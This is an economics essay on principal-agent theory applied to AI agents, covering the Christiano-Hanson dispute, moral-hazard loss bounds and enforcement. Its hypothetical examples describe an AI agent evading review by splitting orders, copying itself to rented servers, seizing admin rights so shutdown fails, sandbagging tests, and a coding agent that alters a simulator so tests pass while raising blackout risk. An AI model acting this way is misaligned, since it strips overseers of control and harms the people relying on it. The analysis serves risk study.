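# Agency costs when an AI agent can renegotiate, evade or seize control of its own enforcement

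## The dispute over agency costs and AI, and the assumption it turns on

A principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, hands a task to another, the agent, who may want something else. For example, an owner may hire a manager who would rather have an easy life, or an investor may take advice from someone who is paid by commission. The principal can't watch everything the agent does, so she can lose out when their aims differ. Economists have built many models to work out how much she loses, and the loss is usually limited. Since 2019 economists and AI researchers have argued over whether it would also be limited if the agent were an AI that wanted something other than what its principal wants.

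The argument uses three terms. An *agency rent* is whatever the agent receives beyond the least it would accept for the work. Suppose a manager would do the job for $100,000 but collects $120,000, because the owner can't tell hard work from good luck and has to offer a generous bonus to make hard work worthwhile. The rent is $20,000. The *no-contract payoff* is what the principal would have had if she had never delegated. *Enforcement* is whatever carries out the contract's rewards, penalties, dismissal and shutdown, such as courts and payroll departments for people, or access controls and a power switch for software. Most of the models don't represent enforcement explicitly and assume that the agent can't stop someone from withholding its bonus.

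### Christiano's scenario and Hanson's reply

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, started the argument with *What failure looks like* (2019). It describes a slower failure in two parts, rather than a malicious machine that takes everyone by surprise.

The first part is about proxies, the measurable stand-ins for what people care about. Trial and error works well on goals that can be measured quickly. A system can learn to reduce reported crime by trying thousands of tactics, some of which only hide crimes. Learning to prevent crime is much harder because the feedback is slow and unclear. As machine learning gets better at hitting measurable targets, the targets become worse measures of what they stood for. Companies make their profits by manipulating customers, and police forces suppress complaints. People do get richer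 for a while, and there may be no point at which everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

The second part is about systems that seek influence. Training searches through many policies (rules for choosing actions) and keeps the ones that score well. A policy that mainly seeks influence would also score well, since performing well in training is a good way to gain influence later. Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce such policies. One reason for worry is that many different goals would lead a system to seek influence. But training works by making small changes to policies that already do well, so it might settle on roughly the right behavior before a system is sophisticated enough to benefit from faking it.

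If influence-seekers survive training, they make themselves useful and look harmless for as long as that benefits them. This stops benefiting them once society depends so heavily on automation that it couldn't recover if many systems failed together. At that point an automated company may "just take the money and run", or military leaders may give an order that nobody carries out.

The economist Robin Hanson read this as a claim about agency costs and replied within the year. *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* agrees that agents earn rents when principals and rival agents can't see all that they know and do. But it argues that rents and failures should grow roughly in proportion to the activity, so that people who get twice as much out of their agents lose about twice as much to them. Christiano seemed to need the losses to grow faster than the gains until people ended up far worse off than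 before, and Hanson knew of nothing in the literature to support that. Economists have found that many things make agency harder, including hidden actions, noisy outcomes, impatience, and agents who are hard to replace or who can coordinate with one another. They have not found that smarter agents make it harder, other things equal. The standard models assume agents who reason perfectly, and typically yield "limited and modest agency rents and failures".

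Hanson gives the example of a twelve-year-old monarch who needs ministers to run the kingdom, and suspects that the child is better off, on average, with more capable ministers to choose from. Hanson therefore places the burden of argument on those who say that delegating to an AI is nothing like most of the agency relations economists have studied.

An agent that reasons perfectly still collects only a modest rent if its contract is well designed and someone reliable enforces it. But a model in which every agent reasons perfectly can't be used to study what happens as agents grow more capable, because capability never varies in it. The agent in these models also can't bribe the judge, because it chooses from a short list of actions that the modeler wrote down, typically whether to work or shirk, or whether to report a cost truthfully.

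The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong addressed that gap by arguing that agents betray their principals when they can get away with it. Some regents, for example, have deposed child kings. Economists find modest losses because they mostly study settings where strong institutions punish betrayal. Carlier and Davidson (2020) point out in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* that the models assume someone can enforce the contract, and that institutions might not be able to do so with advanced AI. This changes the burden of proof somewhat. Hanson is right that anyone who predicts unprecedented losses owes an argument, but anyone who applies an existing result to a new case also needs to argue that the conditions behind it still hold.

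### What Carlier and Davidson found

Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed the literature with this dispute in mind and questioned several of the people involved. They found that Christiano and Hanson disagreed less than it had seemed. Christiano told them that the scenario needs only ordinary agency rents. In his scenario, AI systems do useful work and keep a little more than they need, while humans gain in absolute terms, much as Americans gain from China's rise. Trouble comes later, when AI systems as a class have grown rich from their rents and a conflict breaks out, either over scarce resources or with weapons. Even without a conflict, humans have a smaller share of influence over the future.

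In their own example, an agent spends her wages on a gun and later shoots the principal. The principal suffers a terrible loss, but none of it is agency rent, because principal-agent models estimate how much the agent collects and don't cover what she does with it afterwards.

Rents still matter, because they are what would make AI systems rich in the first place. Carlier and Davidson say that complex and opaque tasks push rents up because they are hard to monitor. They also say that copying an AI system is far easier than training another skilled worker, so a principal may have many near-identical agents competing for the job, which lowers rents. They doubt that the question "how big are AI agency rents?" has a general answer.

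They also list reasons for caution about the models themselves. After an extensive search, they found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent, which is the case that matters most here. The models are also brittle, and small changes in their assumptions can completely change the best contract. Nearly all of them assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent. The economist Daniel Garrett told them it would be easy to write a model without that assumption, in which the principal rewards an outcome without realizing that a lethal method would also achieve it. Such a model is so simple that few economists have bothered to write one, and their lack of interest is no evidence that such a case can't arise. Finally, on enforcement, they quote the textbook *Contract Theory*, which takes as its benchmark a legal system in which any lawful contract "will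 be enforced perfectly by a court".

In the discussion below the review, Hanson objected that he had only made a claim about the burden of argument, and that one can call any theory in any field brittle and limited. He has a point about brittleness, since every theory depends on its assumptions. Carlier and Davidson agreed that new agency models could be useful. The complaint about enforcement is different because it concerns one specific assumption and includes the direction in which the result moves if that assumption fails.

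Carlier and Davidson list five general difficulties in descending order of seriousness and put enforcement only fourth. They think Hanson's critique fails mainly because Christiano never predicted unusual rents. That seems right about the exchange, but it understates the importance of assuming that contracts can be enforced. In their reading, the big loss comes from a conflict that AI systems enter once they are rich enough. Whether the systems would gain from that conflict depends on whether anyone can still punish them for it. The lack of models of weak principals matters for a similar reason, because an unintelligent principal may overpay, but a good court still protects what she owns.

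Christiano has since become more alarmed. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), Christiano told a Toronto audience in November 2026 that an AI takeover within three years is "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

Carlier and Davidson offer one general reason to expect enforceable contracts. They argue that people who can't hold AIs to their contracts will promptly notice and stop using those AIs, so wherever people are using AIs, the contracts probably work. Most bad products disappear this way, and the argument deserves to be taken seriously.

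A reader of the review raised several doubts about it. "Promptly notice" assumes a period of trial and error, which excludes both a sudden jump in capability and an agent that behaves well until it no longer has to. In the first half of Christiano's scenario, most people are content and growing richer, and don't want to stop. People might also notice that enforcement is patchy, judge the losses small next to the benefits, and carry on until something rare and very large goes wrong. The same reader granted that the chance to learn from mistakes has some value. Carlier and Davidson themselves add in a footnote that competition, for instance in wartime, could make it worthwhile for a principal to delegate despite a known risk of catastrophe, even though humanity as a whole would lose.

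The argument applies to agents that misbehave early and visibly, but it hardly applies to the kind of agent Christiano described, whose best plan is to perform well until nobody can stop it.

### What counts as a contract with an AI

In this dispute, "contract" has the economist's broad meaning of any arrangement that ties what an agent gets to what it does, so an AI doesn't have to sign a document to have one. Some lawyers would like AIs to be able to make legal contracts too. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that giving AIs the right to make contracts and hold property would lower the risk of catastrophic conflict.

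For an AI agent, that arrangement starts with training, when rewards reinforce some behavior and weaken other behavior. After training, the operator decides which files, accounts and tools the agent may use, how much computing power it gets, and whether and when to shut it down. Carlier and Davidson suggest reading "wage" in the models as "computing power". The rent is then the computing power the agent gets to use for its own purposes.

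The closest parallel is between a contract and a reward function, the rule that assigns a value to each thing the agent might do. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) develop it in detail in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*. OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing video game, and the system learned to score highly by circling a few targets without finishing the race. The designers had written an incomplete contract, one that doesn't say what to do in every situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that this is routine and largely unavoidable, as it is in employment contracts, because people can't foresee every case and can't always describe or check the ones they do foresee.

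Human contracts have gaps, which courts, employers, gossip and conscience fill. All of these except conscience are forms of outside enforcement. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow the example of a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. When a vase stands in the way, the robot knocks it over, because its reward function doesn't mention vases. A human mover with the same terms would walk around it, since the mover may have to pay for the damage, may lose the job, and would probably feel bad about it. It is doubtful that similar constraints work on machines. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, warns that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work on AI agents as they do on people.

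An AI agent may also be able to reach the systems that enforce its limits. A dishonest manager usually can't rewrite the court's records, but the rules that limit an AI agent are mostly software, often running on the same network where the agent works. Writing and altering software is one of the things current agents do best.

One commenter on Carlier and Davidson's review thought the worry about enforcement rests on a confusion. In the commenter's view, people delegate to an AI by setting its motivation, and that motivation is the contract, which enforces itself without a court. An agent generally has reason to keep its current goals, because it would be less likely to achieve them if its goals changed.

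The commenter added two caveats. First, bargaining can give an agent a reason to change its own goals, for instance when a partner refuses to work with anyone inclined to steal. Second, the "contract" may be a large program that no human understands, including a part that makes plans, in which case the agent might want to modify the program to make itself smarter. The reply was that principal-agent models put motivation in the agent's utility function, which describes what the agent wants, and enforcement among the background assumptions, and that specifying one does not determine the other.

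The larger difficulty is that the objection assumes training installs the motivation its designers had in mind. If it does, there is hardly an agency problem left. Christiano and the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton say it doesn't. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that, in their view, today's methods give a system an incentive to get a high score, which is different from teaching it to help people. If they are right and the motivation comes out slightly wrong, the agent's tendency to preserve its goals works against the principal, because the agent has a reason to protect the wrong goal from correction. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a robot that predicts its rewards will be rewritten and withholds information to keep the old ones. A self-enforcing motivation is therefore very valuable if training succeeds, but it makes a failed training run harder to repair.

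### Three ways to alter enforcement, and two sizes of loss

Suppose a firm that buys and resells machine parts owns $10 million in cash, stock and equipment, which is its no-contract payoff. It is considering handing its purchasing to an AI agent, which would choose suppliers, negotiate prices, place orders and pay invoices. Good purchasing would save $1.2 million and use $200,000 of computing, for a surplus of $1 million. But training has given the agent its own uses for computing time, and the firm can't check every order. So the firm offers the agent an extra $200,000 of computing for orders that turn out well, and it withholds a few contracts from the agent, which costs another $100,000 in lost savings. The extra computing is the agency rent. The firm ends up with $10.7 million, compared with $11 million if the agent were perfectly faithful.

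If the firm's no-contract payoff is V, the surplus from delegating is S, the rent is R and the savings lost to caution are D, the firm ends with V + S − R − D. It will delegate only if it expects at least V, so R + D can't be larger than S. A loss no larger than the gains from delegating is a *bounded loss*, and it leaves the principal no worse off than with no contract. A limit on how much the agent can lose, which economists call limited liability, tends to raise R, but the firm can still decline to delegate.

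The reasoning assumes that the firm can foresee roughly what the contract will cost and is free to refuse it, and that enforcement keeps the agent's takings down to R. If the agent, which can pay invoices, also diverts an amount X from what the firm already owned, the firm ends with V + S − R − D − X, and S does not limit X. If X is $4 million, the firm has $6.7 million left, far less than if it had never delegated. This is an *unbounded loss*, one that the gains from delegating do not limit, because it can include what the principal owned beforehand. It needn't be infinite, or even especially large. Carlier and Davidson's claim that people would stop using such agents amounts to saying that firms will foresee X and will still be able to refuse when they do.

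An agent can get past the terms in three ways, and the losses behave differently in each.

- **Renegotiating.** The agent gets the principal to change the terms. Two years on, the firm has let its human buyers go, and only the agent knows which suppliers deliver on time. Orders slow down until the firm grants more computing. The off switch still works, but using it would now cost more than giving in. What the firm can lose depends on how badly off it would be if it walked away today, and that may be worse than if it had never delegated.
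- **Evading.** The terms stay as they are and the penalty never reaches the agent. The agent might split large orders so that each stays below the size that triggers a human check, or copy itself to rented servers where the firm can't shut it down. It might simply have nothing left to forfeit. Here the loss depends on how much the agent can get at before the firm notices and cuts off its access.
- **Seizing.** The agent takes over the rights or the machinery by which the principal controls it. It makes itself administrator of the system that grants permissions, and the firm's shutdown command stops working. No term in the contract limits the loss any longer, since the agent now decides which terms apply.

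A single agent may renegotiate, evade and seize control of its enforcement in turn. Having a copy of itself on rented servers strengthens its bargaining position when it asks for more computing power, and an order small enough to avoid review might pay for the administrator's password.

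## How large the losses are when the contract is enforced

An AI agent that can't renegotiate, evade or seize control of its contract's enforcement receives every bonus it earns and no others. It can still cost the principal money, because she can't see how hard it works. Economists call this *moral hazard*, and their standard model gives an exact figure for the loss.

### The hidden-effort model

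The machine-parts firm's purchasing agent is negotiating one deal with a supplier. It gets a good deal with probability 0.9 if it compares every quote and delivery record, and with probability 0.5 if it does the minimum. Careful work costs the agent 10 (all amounts are in thousands of dollars) because it uses computing time the agent would rather spend on its own purposes. A good deal is worth 100 to the firm, and a failed negotiation is worth nothing. The firm can see the result but not how carefully the agent worked.

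The firm moves first, with a take-it-or-leave-it offer that names a payment for each result. The agent accepts or refuses. If it accepts, it chooses how carefully to work before anyone knows how the negotiation will end. Then chance settles the result, and the firm pays what it promised. An offer that gets careful work has to satisfy three constraints:

- **Participation.** The agent must expect at least as much from accepting as from refusing, which here brings it zero.
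- **Incentive.** The agent must expect at least as much from careful work as from careless work.
- **Limited liability.** No payment can be less than zero. The firm can withhold a bonus but can't fine the agent.

Paying for a failed negotiation would only weaken the incentive, so the firm pays a bonus b for a deal and nothing otherwise. Careful work then brings the agent 0.9b − 10 on average, and careless work brings it 0.5b. The agent works carefully if 0.9b − 10 is at least 0.5b, so the smallest bonus that works is 10 / 0.4 = 25. For any effort cost c and success probabilities p (careful) and q (careless), the formulas are:

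bonus = c / (p − q)

rent = p × bonus − c = q × bonus

In the example, the agent expects 22.5 in pay, spends 10 on careful work and keeps a rent of 12.5. The firm has to leave it that much because the agent could expect 12.5 in pay for careless work, which sometimes succeeds. The rent grows quickly when results are a poor guide to effort. If careless work succeeded with probability 0.8, the bonus would have to be 100 and the rent would be 80.

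The rent exists only because of the floor on payments. If the agent had savings, the firm could charge it 12.5 up front for the job. The agent would then gain 12.5 from a deal and lose 12.5 from a failure, for an average gain of 10 with careful work and zero with careless work. It would still work carefully but earn no rent.

Competition doesn't remove the rent in this model, even though AI systems are easy to copy. If another copy of the agent offered to do the job for a bonus of 15, careful work would bring it 3.5 and careless work 7.5, so the firm would expect careless work and turn the offer down. To undercut its rivals, a copy would need something to put at stake.

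Whether the firm pays for careful work depends on how much a deal is worth. If it settles for careless work, it doesn't have to pay anything.

| Value of a deal | Total surplus, careful | Total surplus, careless | Firm's profit, careful | Firm's profit, careless | What the firm buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 50 | 67.5 | 50 | Careful work |
| 57 | 41.3 | 28.5 | 28.8 | 28.5 | Careful work |
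| 56 | 40.4 | 28 | 27.9 | 28 | Careless work |
| 40 | 26 | 20 | 13.5 | 20 | Careless work |

When a deal is worth 40, careful work adds 16 to its expected value and costs the agent only 10, so it would be worth doing. But the firm would have to pay the agent 22.5 to get that extra 16, so it settles for careless work, and the surplus falls from 26 to 20. The firm either pays a rent, as it does when the deal is worth 100, or avoids the rent and gives up some of the gains from delegating.

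### How much surplus moral hazard can waste

*Bounds on the welfare loss from moral hazard with limited liability* (Balmaceda, Balseiro and colleagues, 2016) calculates how large the welfare loss can be. It uses the *welfare-loss ratio*, the best achievable total surplus divided by the surplus under the principal's best available contract. In the example, the ratio is 26 / 20 = 1.3 when a deal is worth 40, and 1 when a deal is worth 100.

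Their model allows any finite number of effort levels and results. Both sides care only about expected payoffs and know all the probabilities, and no result has negative value to the principal. The model also assumes that better results are stronger evidence of greater effort, that each extra percentage point of probability of the best result costs the agent at least as much as the one before, and that total surplus rises with effort to a single peak and then falls.

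Under these assumptions, the worst possible welfare-loss ratio equals the number of effort levels, E, so with two levels the principal's best contract preserves at least half of the achievable surplus.

The two-level case shows why the loss can't be arbitrarily large. The agent's rent from careful work is 0.5b, which is what it would collect by being careless under the same bonus. If careful work is worth doing, the bonus is no larger than the value of a deal, so the rent is at most half that value, which is the whole surplus from careless work. The firm's profit from buying careful work is therefore at least the difference between the two surpluses. Since the firm keeps the whole surplus when it buys careless work, it settles for careless work only when that difference is no larger than the careless surplus. The surplus from careful work is then at most twice the surplus from careless work.

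Balmaceda and colleagues also give limits that depend on the probabilities. One is 1 + ln(r), where r is the probability of the best result under the highest effort divided by its probability under the lowest. In the example r is 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8, so the limit is 1.59. A tighter limit adds 1 to the sum of the relative increases in that probability from one effort level to the next, which here gives 1 + 0.4 / 0.9 = 1.44. The ratio of 1.3 is below both limits and below E, which is 2. When a deal is worth 56, the ratio is 40.4 / 28, which almost reaches the tightest limit.

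When an AI agent can choose among thousands of levels of care, the logarithmic limit is more useful than the limit of E because it doesn't grow with the number of effort levels. It is 3.3 if the highest effort makes the best result ten times more likely, and 5.6 if it makes it a hundred times more likely. Hanson called typical agency losses limited and modest. These results support "limited" for the cases they cover, but in the worst of those cases the contract yields less than a fifth of the achievable surplus. The results don't show how common such cases are.

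The contract behind these results pays a bonus only for the best outcome. If outcomes varied continuously, it would have to pay an infinite bonus for an event of probability zero, which Balmaceda and colleagues admit is unrealistic. Most real contracts are simpler, and many are linear, meaning that the agent gets a fixed share of the proceeds. The worst-case ratio for linear contracts is also E, under slightly different assumptions, but a linear contract may do better or worse than the optimal one in a particular case. The limits apply only to a single agent. Balmaceda and colleagues cite earlier work on teams in which the ratio can grow without limit when each agent's effort is worth little without the others'.

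Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, applied a linear contract to AI agents. The agent secretly chooses which language model to run and how many tokens to use on a question (tokens are the word fragments by which providers usually charge). The principal sees only the quality of the answer and pays the agent a share of the answer's value. Quality rises with the number of tokens and levels off at the model's ceiling. If the share is small, the agent uses a few tokens on a cheap model. Above some threshold, it may switch to a better one.

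With only one model available, the principal does best by paying the agent a share equal to the square root of the smallest share at which it would spend any tokens. If that smallest share is 4%, she pays 20%. By Sreenivas and Larson's formulas, she then keeps 64% of what an answer at the model's ceiling would be worth, the agent keeps about 10%, and the welfare-loss ratio is only 1.13. They fitted their contract model to pairs of open-weight models answering math and general-knowledge questions. When simple learning algorithms played both principal and agent, they settled close to the predicted contract.

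The welfare-loss ratio measures total surplus, but the principal may care more about her own share. In the table, when the value of a deal rises from 56 to 57, total surplus jumps from 28 to 41.3 and the ratio drops to 1. But the firm's profit rises by only 0.8, and the other 12.5 goes to the agent. A ratio of 1 means the contract wasted no surplus, but the agent can still collect a large rent. In the two-level case, the principal can always get at least half of the best achievable total. She can take the surplus from careless work, or pay for careful work and keep at least the difference between the two surpluses, whichever is larger.

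### What the limit rests on

These findings depend on four conditions. No outcome can be worth less than zero to the principal. She must know every action the agent could take and how likely each one is to produce each outcome. Someone must carry out the penalties, which in this model means withholding the bonus. Finally, the principal must be free not to contract, a freedom she can lose once she depends on the agent.

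Suppose only the first condition fails. A deal earns the firm 28, and a failed negotiation costs it 28 because a production line stops. The agent has no money to repay that loss. Careful work would create a surplus of 12.4, but the firm would lose 0.1 on average after paying the bonus needed to get it. Careless work would bring the firm exactly zero. The firm therefore has no reason to delegate, and the whole 12.4 is lost. The welfare-loss ratio is unbounded because the surplus under the firm's best contract is zero.

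Even so, the firm ends up no worse off than if it had never considered delegating. The welfare-loss ratio compares what the parties achieved with what they could have achieved, so it can be unlimited even when the loss itself is bounded. But the freedom to refuse a bad contract protects a principal only if she knows what the agent can do.

### Actions the principal doesn't know about

In the earlier example, the deal was worth 100 to the firm and the agent's bonus was 25. If the agent can also win the supplier over by leaking the firm's confidential designs, it can guarantee a deal at a cost to itself of only 5, but the firm loses designs worth 500. The agent gets 20 from leaking and 12.5 from careful work, so it leaks. With the contract enforced as written, the firm receives 100 from the deal, pays the bonus of 25 and loses 500, which leaves it 425 worse off than before.

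This is the kind of model Daniel Garrett said would be easy to write, with numbers filled in. A few published models resemble it. In one, an employer doesn't realize that an employee can improve short-run results at the expense of later profits, and the employee does so. Skeptics say we learn little from such models because the conclusion follows almost immediately from the assumptions. Hanson replied that the same is true of supply and demand, which is still a useful model. He is right that simplicity is no objection, but a model that assumes the principal overlooks a ruinous action can't be used to estimate how often principals do so, which is what matters most here.

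Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, study a principal who must choose an AI agent's rewards and permissions without knowing what it wants or which actions it is capable of. She can test the agent first. A capable agent can fail on purpose, which AI researchers call *sandbagging*, but an incapable one can't pass.

In one example, the principal uses test results to decide which actions to permit. If more capable agents also have aims closer to hers, she does as well as if she had known everything about the agents from the start, because strong test results are then a sign of good aims. If more capable agents have aims further from hers, the tests don't help, and the best she can do is permit every agent the same actions, whatever its results.

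Bergemann and colleagues still assume that the principal has a complete list of the actions any agent might take, though she doesn't know which ones this agent can take. They also assume that she can commit to her rewards and that an action she forbids stays forbidden. She could rule out leaking the designs only if someone had thought to put it on the list.

### Objectives that leave something out

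The principal may also know what she values but be unable to write it all down. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several features of the world but can include only some of them in an AI's objective. She prefers more of each feature, but resources are limited, so more of one eventually means less of another. The AI keeps improving the features in its objective and gives no weight to the rest.

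One example is a system that recommends content. Its designer cares about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four, and because attention is limited, the squares of the four can't add up to more than 100. Suppose each starts at 5, for a total of 20. If the objective includes only ad revenue and engagement quality, the system ends up with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two. The total drops to about 14.1, so the designer would have been better off leaving the system alone.

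The fall in that case is moderate because diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem covers cases where the omitted features can fall further. For any level of value, however low, an AI that keeps optimizing will eventually push the principal below it if some omitted feature can fall far enough. This holds whichever features she wrote down and however the AI searches for improvements. The theorem requires that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to something either impossible or undesirable.

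The loss can therefore grow without limit only if something the principal values can get worse without limit. The machine-parts firm has $10 million to lose, so an omission in its agent's objective can't cost it more than that unless the firm is liable for harm to others. But the loss can still exceed what the firm gains from delegating.

The AI in this model always pursues exactly the objective it received, and the harm comes from giving it that objective permanently. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. In one, the AI has to leave every feature omitted from its objective unchanged, so that any improvement in the objective is a real improvement. This works in the model, though they concede that it is hard to keep an AI from affecting a large and unknown set of things.

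Under the other remedy, the human checks in at regular intervals and either updates the objective or switches the AI off. Against the worst imaginable AI, one that does enormous damage for a tiny gain, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately, which yields nothing. The results are better if the AI doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly compared with the time between check-ins. The human can then guarantee steady improvement, up to a point, by always giving it the features she currently cares about most. Using both remedies together, she can reach the best possible state. Fixing an incomplete objective this way requires that the AI not hinder her from revising it, and an agent that can resist correction takes away that power.

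Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, are more pessimistic about fixed objectives. They study objectives that reward outcomes and ignore how the agent reached them. Their baseline is the result the designer could expect from an agent that knows nothing about its environment or her preferences, which represents the situation before anyone deployed an AI. They define a catastrophe as a result below a threshold set at or below this baseline. True rewards lie between −1 and 1 in their model, so the loss can't be infinite, but a catastrophe more than cancels the gains from using the AI.

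One example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its objective depends on the number of power outages and whether the code passes simulated tests. Most outages happen because safety equipment shuts down part of the grid when a sensor reading crosses a threshold. So the agent loosens the thresholds and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. Recorded outages fall, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout is much greater. The designers could forbid this trick once they had thought of it, but there are too many others to list in advance.

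Their central theorem gives the minimum information about the designer's preferences that an objective must contain for a highly capable agent to pursue it safely. This minimum is the product of two quantities. One reflects how much information it takes to pick out a safe outcome, and the other reflects how many alternatives the objective has to cover, since any particular safe outcome may be unattainable. For the coding agent, they suggest terabytes for a single outcome, multiplied by millions or billions of alternatives.

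That conclusion depends heavily on how rare safe outcomes are. Suppose that optimizing an arbitrary objective would score 0.01, the safety threshold is 0.5, and no outcome can be reached with a probability above one in a billion. The formula then requires an objective of at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes, which any AI company could supply. The theorem also assumes that learning whether one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other, although people and machines both generalize. Marklund and colleagues partly address this with a version in which the agent generalizes perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between them. They argue that the requirement would still be enormous, but leave more realistic kinds of generalization to later work. The theorem therefore shows how a fixed objective can fail, but doesn't establish that objectives used in practice will.

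In this model, unlike the agency models Hanson relied on, the agent's capability can vary. A random or simple agent is safe because it lacks the skill to do much harm, but a highly capable agent with the same flawed objective causes a catastrophe. Marklund and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, some limited degree of optimization beats the baseline even when the objective contains very little information. Developers already do something similar when they keep a trained model close to its starting point or stop training early, though the AI also achieves less as a result.

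### Whether market prices can do a contract's work

If an owner can't write or enforce a contract about how an agent uses its computing power, market prices might still restrain the agent. Gabor Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, modeled this for a whole economy in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026). In his model, firms give computing capacity to AI agents, which divide it between useful work and an unauthorized task. An agent values both its firm's expected profit and a score from the unauthorized task, such as one earned by passing an evaluation without solving the underlying problem. Each extra unit of diverted capacity adds less to the score than the one before. The owner knows what the agent values but can't control how it uses the capacity.

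Falling wages discourage agents from diverting computing. When agents divert more, firms have less useful AI and want fewer workers. The number of workers is fixed, so wages fall. With cheaper labor and scarcer useful AI, each remaining unit of useful computing earns more at the margin, so an agent gives up more profit by diverting it. If the unauthorized score matters little enough to the agent, it may divert nothing, even though it has the wrong goal.

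Pinter also assumes that diversion raises the probability of a common loss, an event that destroys part of everyone's income. A common loss reduces profits but doesn't change the agents' scores. If agents expect a lot of diversion, they expect less reward from useful work and divert more, so the same economy can settle into very different states. In one illustration, where a common loss destroys 99% of income, agents divert about 3% of capacity in the best state and about 87% in the worst. By the model's formula, the probability of a common loss is roughly 99% in the worst state, and even in the best state it is still roughly 14% under market discipline.

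In an economy with one sector, private owners typically install too much AI, because each ignores the effect on wages and on the common risk. With two sectors, they can install too little. Pinter gives a numerical example with a software sector, whose agents divert a great deal, and a device sector, whose agents divert almost nothing. Extra capacity in the device sector makes software relatively scarce and expensive, so the software agents return to useful work and total diversion falls. In this example, a tax on AI capacity in the software sector would raise welfare, while the same tax on devices would lower it.

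In an extension of the model, owners can pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make the unauthorized score harder to earn. More verification reduces diversion at each firm. But when every firm verifies more, production expands and wages rise, which makes useful work less profitable and offsets part of the benefit. Moving a little spending from AI capacity to verification still raises welfare.

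To get rough estimates, Pinter asked four AI models for plausible values, three times each. Their central answers imply that agents divert between 1% and 7% of capacity and that the probability of a common loss is between 0.1% and 1.3%. This is weak evidence because the calculation used the models' own guesses about diversion, so low diversion was to be expected. The models also supplied 36 scenarios, two of which imply that a common loss is more likely than not (about 68% and 83%).

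Prices can restrain these agents only because the agents care about profit. An agent that valued only the unauthorized score would ignore the rising return to useful work. The model also limits diversion. An agent can divert only the capacity its firm gave it, and diverting everything is never worthwhile because production collapses without some useful AI. An owner's freedom to refuse a contract gives only partial protection. By refusing, she avoids the damage her own agent would have done, but other people's agents can still lower her no-contract payoff. Workers in the model delegated nothing, yet in a common loss they lose the same share of their income as the firms' owners do.

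## When the penalty cannot match the harm: limited assets and evasion

When the purchasing agent leaked the firm's designs, the firm lost 500 (amounts are again in thousands of dollars) and could have withheld at most a bonus of 25 from the agent. People usually deal with such temptations by adding a penalty for misconduct. Whether the penalty works depends on how often the agent gets caught, how much it has to lose, and what it would cost the agent to escape it.

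### Rare but heavy penalties

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, treats lawbreaking as an ordinary choice. People break a rule if they expect to do better that way than by spending their time and resources on something else. Suppose an offense brings a gain g, the authorities catch the offender with probability q, and the penalty is F. Someone who cares only about the average outcome will obey the rule if

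q × F ≥ g

For example, a supplier might offer the purchasing agent a kickback of computing time, worth 50 to the agent, for choosing overpriced parts. If the firm detects half of all kickbacks, the penalty has to be at least 100 to deter the agent.

The firm would get the same effect by detecting one kickback in a hundred and charging 5,000. Detection takes auditors and records, while a large fine costs little more to collect than a small one. Becker concluded that if offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is to make detection very rare and the penalty very heavy. The case is even stronger if they dislike risk, but it fails if they like it. Becker thought American criminals of the time liked risk, because they seemed to respond more to the chance of conviction than to the severity of punishment.

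Nobody can pay a fine larger than what they own. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) includes this limit in its model. If an act does harm h and q is the probability of being fined, the ideal fine is h / q, which makes the expected fine equal to the harm. People who own less than that will offend too often. When the authorities can choose both the fine and the amount of detection, and offenders are indifferent to risk, the best fine takes everything the offender owns. Even then, some harmful acts should be left undeterred, because preventing them would cost more than the harm they do.

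### Agents that cannot pay for the harm

Lawyers call people *judgment-proof* if they can't pay what a court orders them to pay. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) showed that such people take too little care and take up dangerous activities that they would avoid if they had to pay the full cost. They do so because, to someone who owns $30,000, a liability of $100,000 is no worse than one of $30,000. Shavell's example of such an activity is an electric utility with $100 million in assets building a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage.

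Suppose the purchasing agent might order faulty parts that cause an accident costing 1,000. Checking the parts would cost the agent 30 in computing time and cut the probability of an accident from 10% to 5%. Checking is worthwhile because it prevents 50 of expected harm. But if the agent can lose only what it owns, checking saves it 5% of that amount. It therefore won't check unless it owns at least 600.

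The agent in this example is strictly liable, meaning it pays for every accident it causes. Under a negligence rule, it would pay only if it had skipped the check. Checking would then remove the whole 10% risk of having to pay, so an agent that owned 300 would check. Shavell proves that, for this reason, negligence rules generally get proper care from poorer parties than strict liability does. But a court would have to find out whether the agent made the check, which may be as hard for the court as for the firm.

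Voluntary insurance doesn't solve this problem. If the person with $30,000 bought full cover against the $100,000 liability, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses the victim would otherwise bear. In Shavell's model, people who are indifferent to risk never buy such insurance, and people who dislike risk buy it only if they have enough assets. Buyers may also become less careful if the insurer can't observe their precautions.

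A cap on what the agent can lose also affects which precautions it takes. *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution* explains that insolvent injurers may prefer precautions that make accidents less likely over those that make them less severe. An agent that owns 300 gains nothing by cutting an accident's harm from 10,000 to 1,000, since it loses everything either way. Its accidents might therefore be fairly rare but far more damaging than necessary.

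### What an AI agent has to lose

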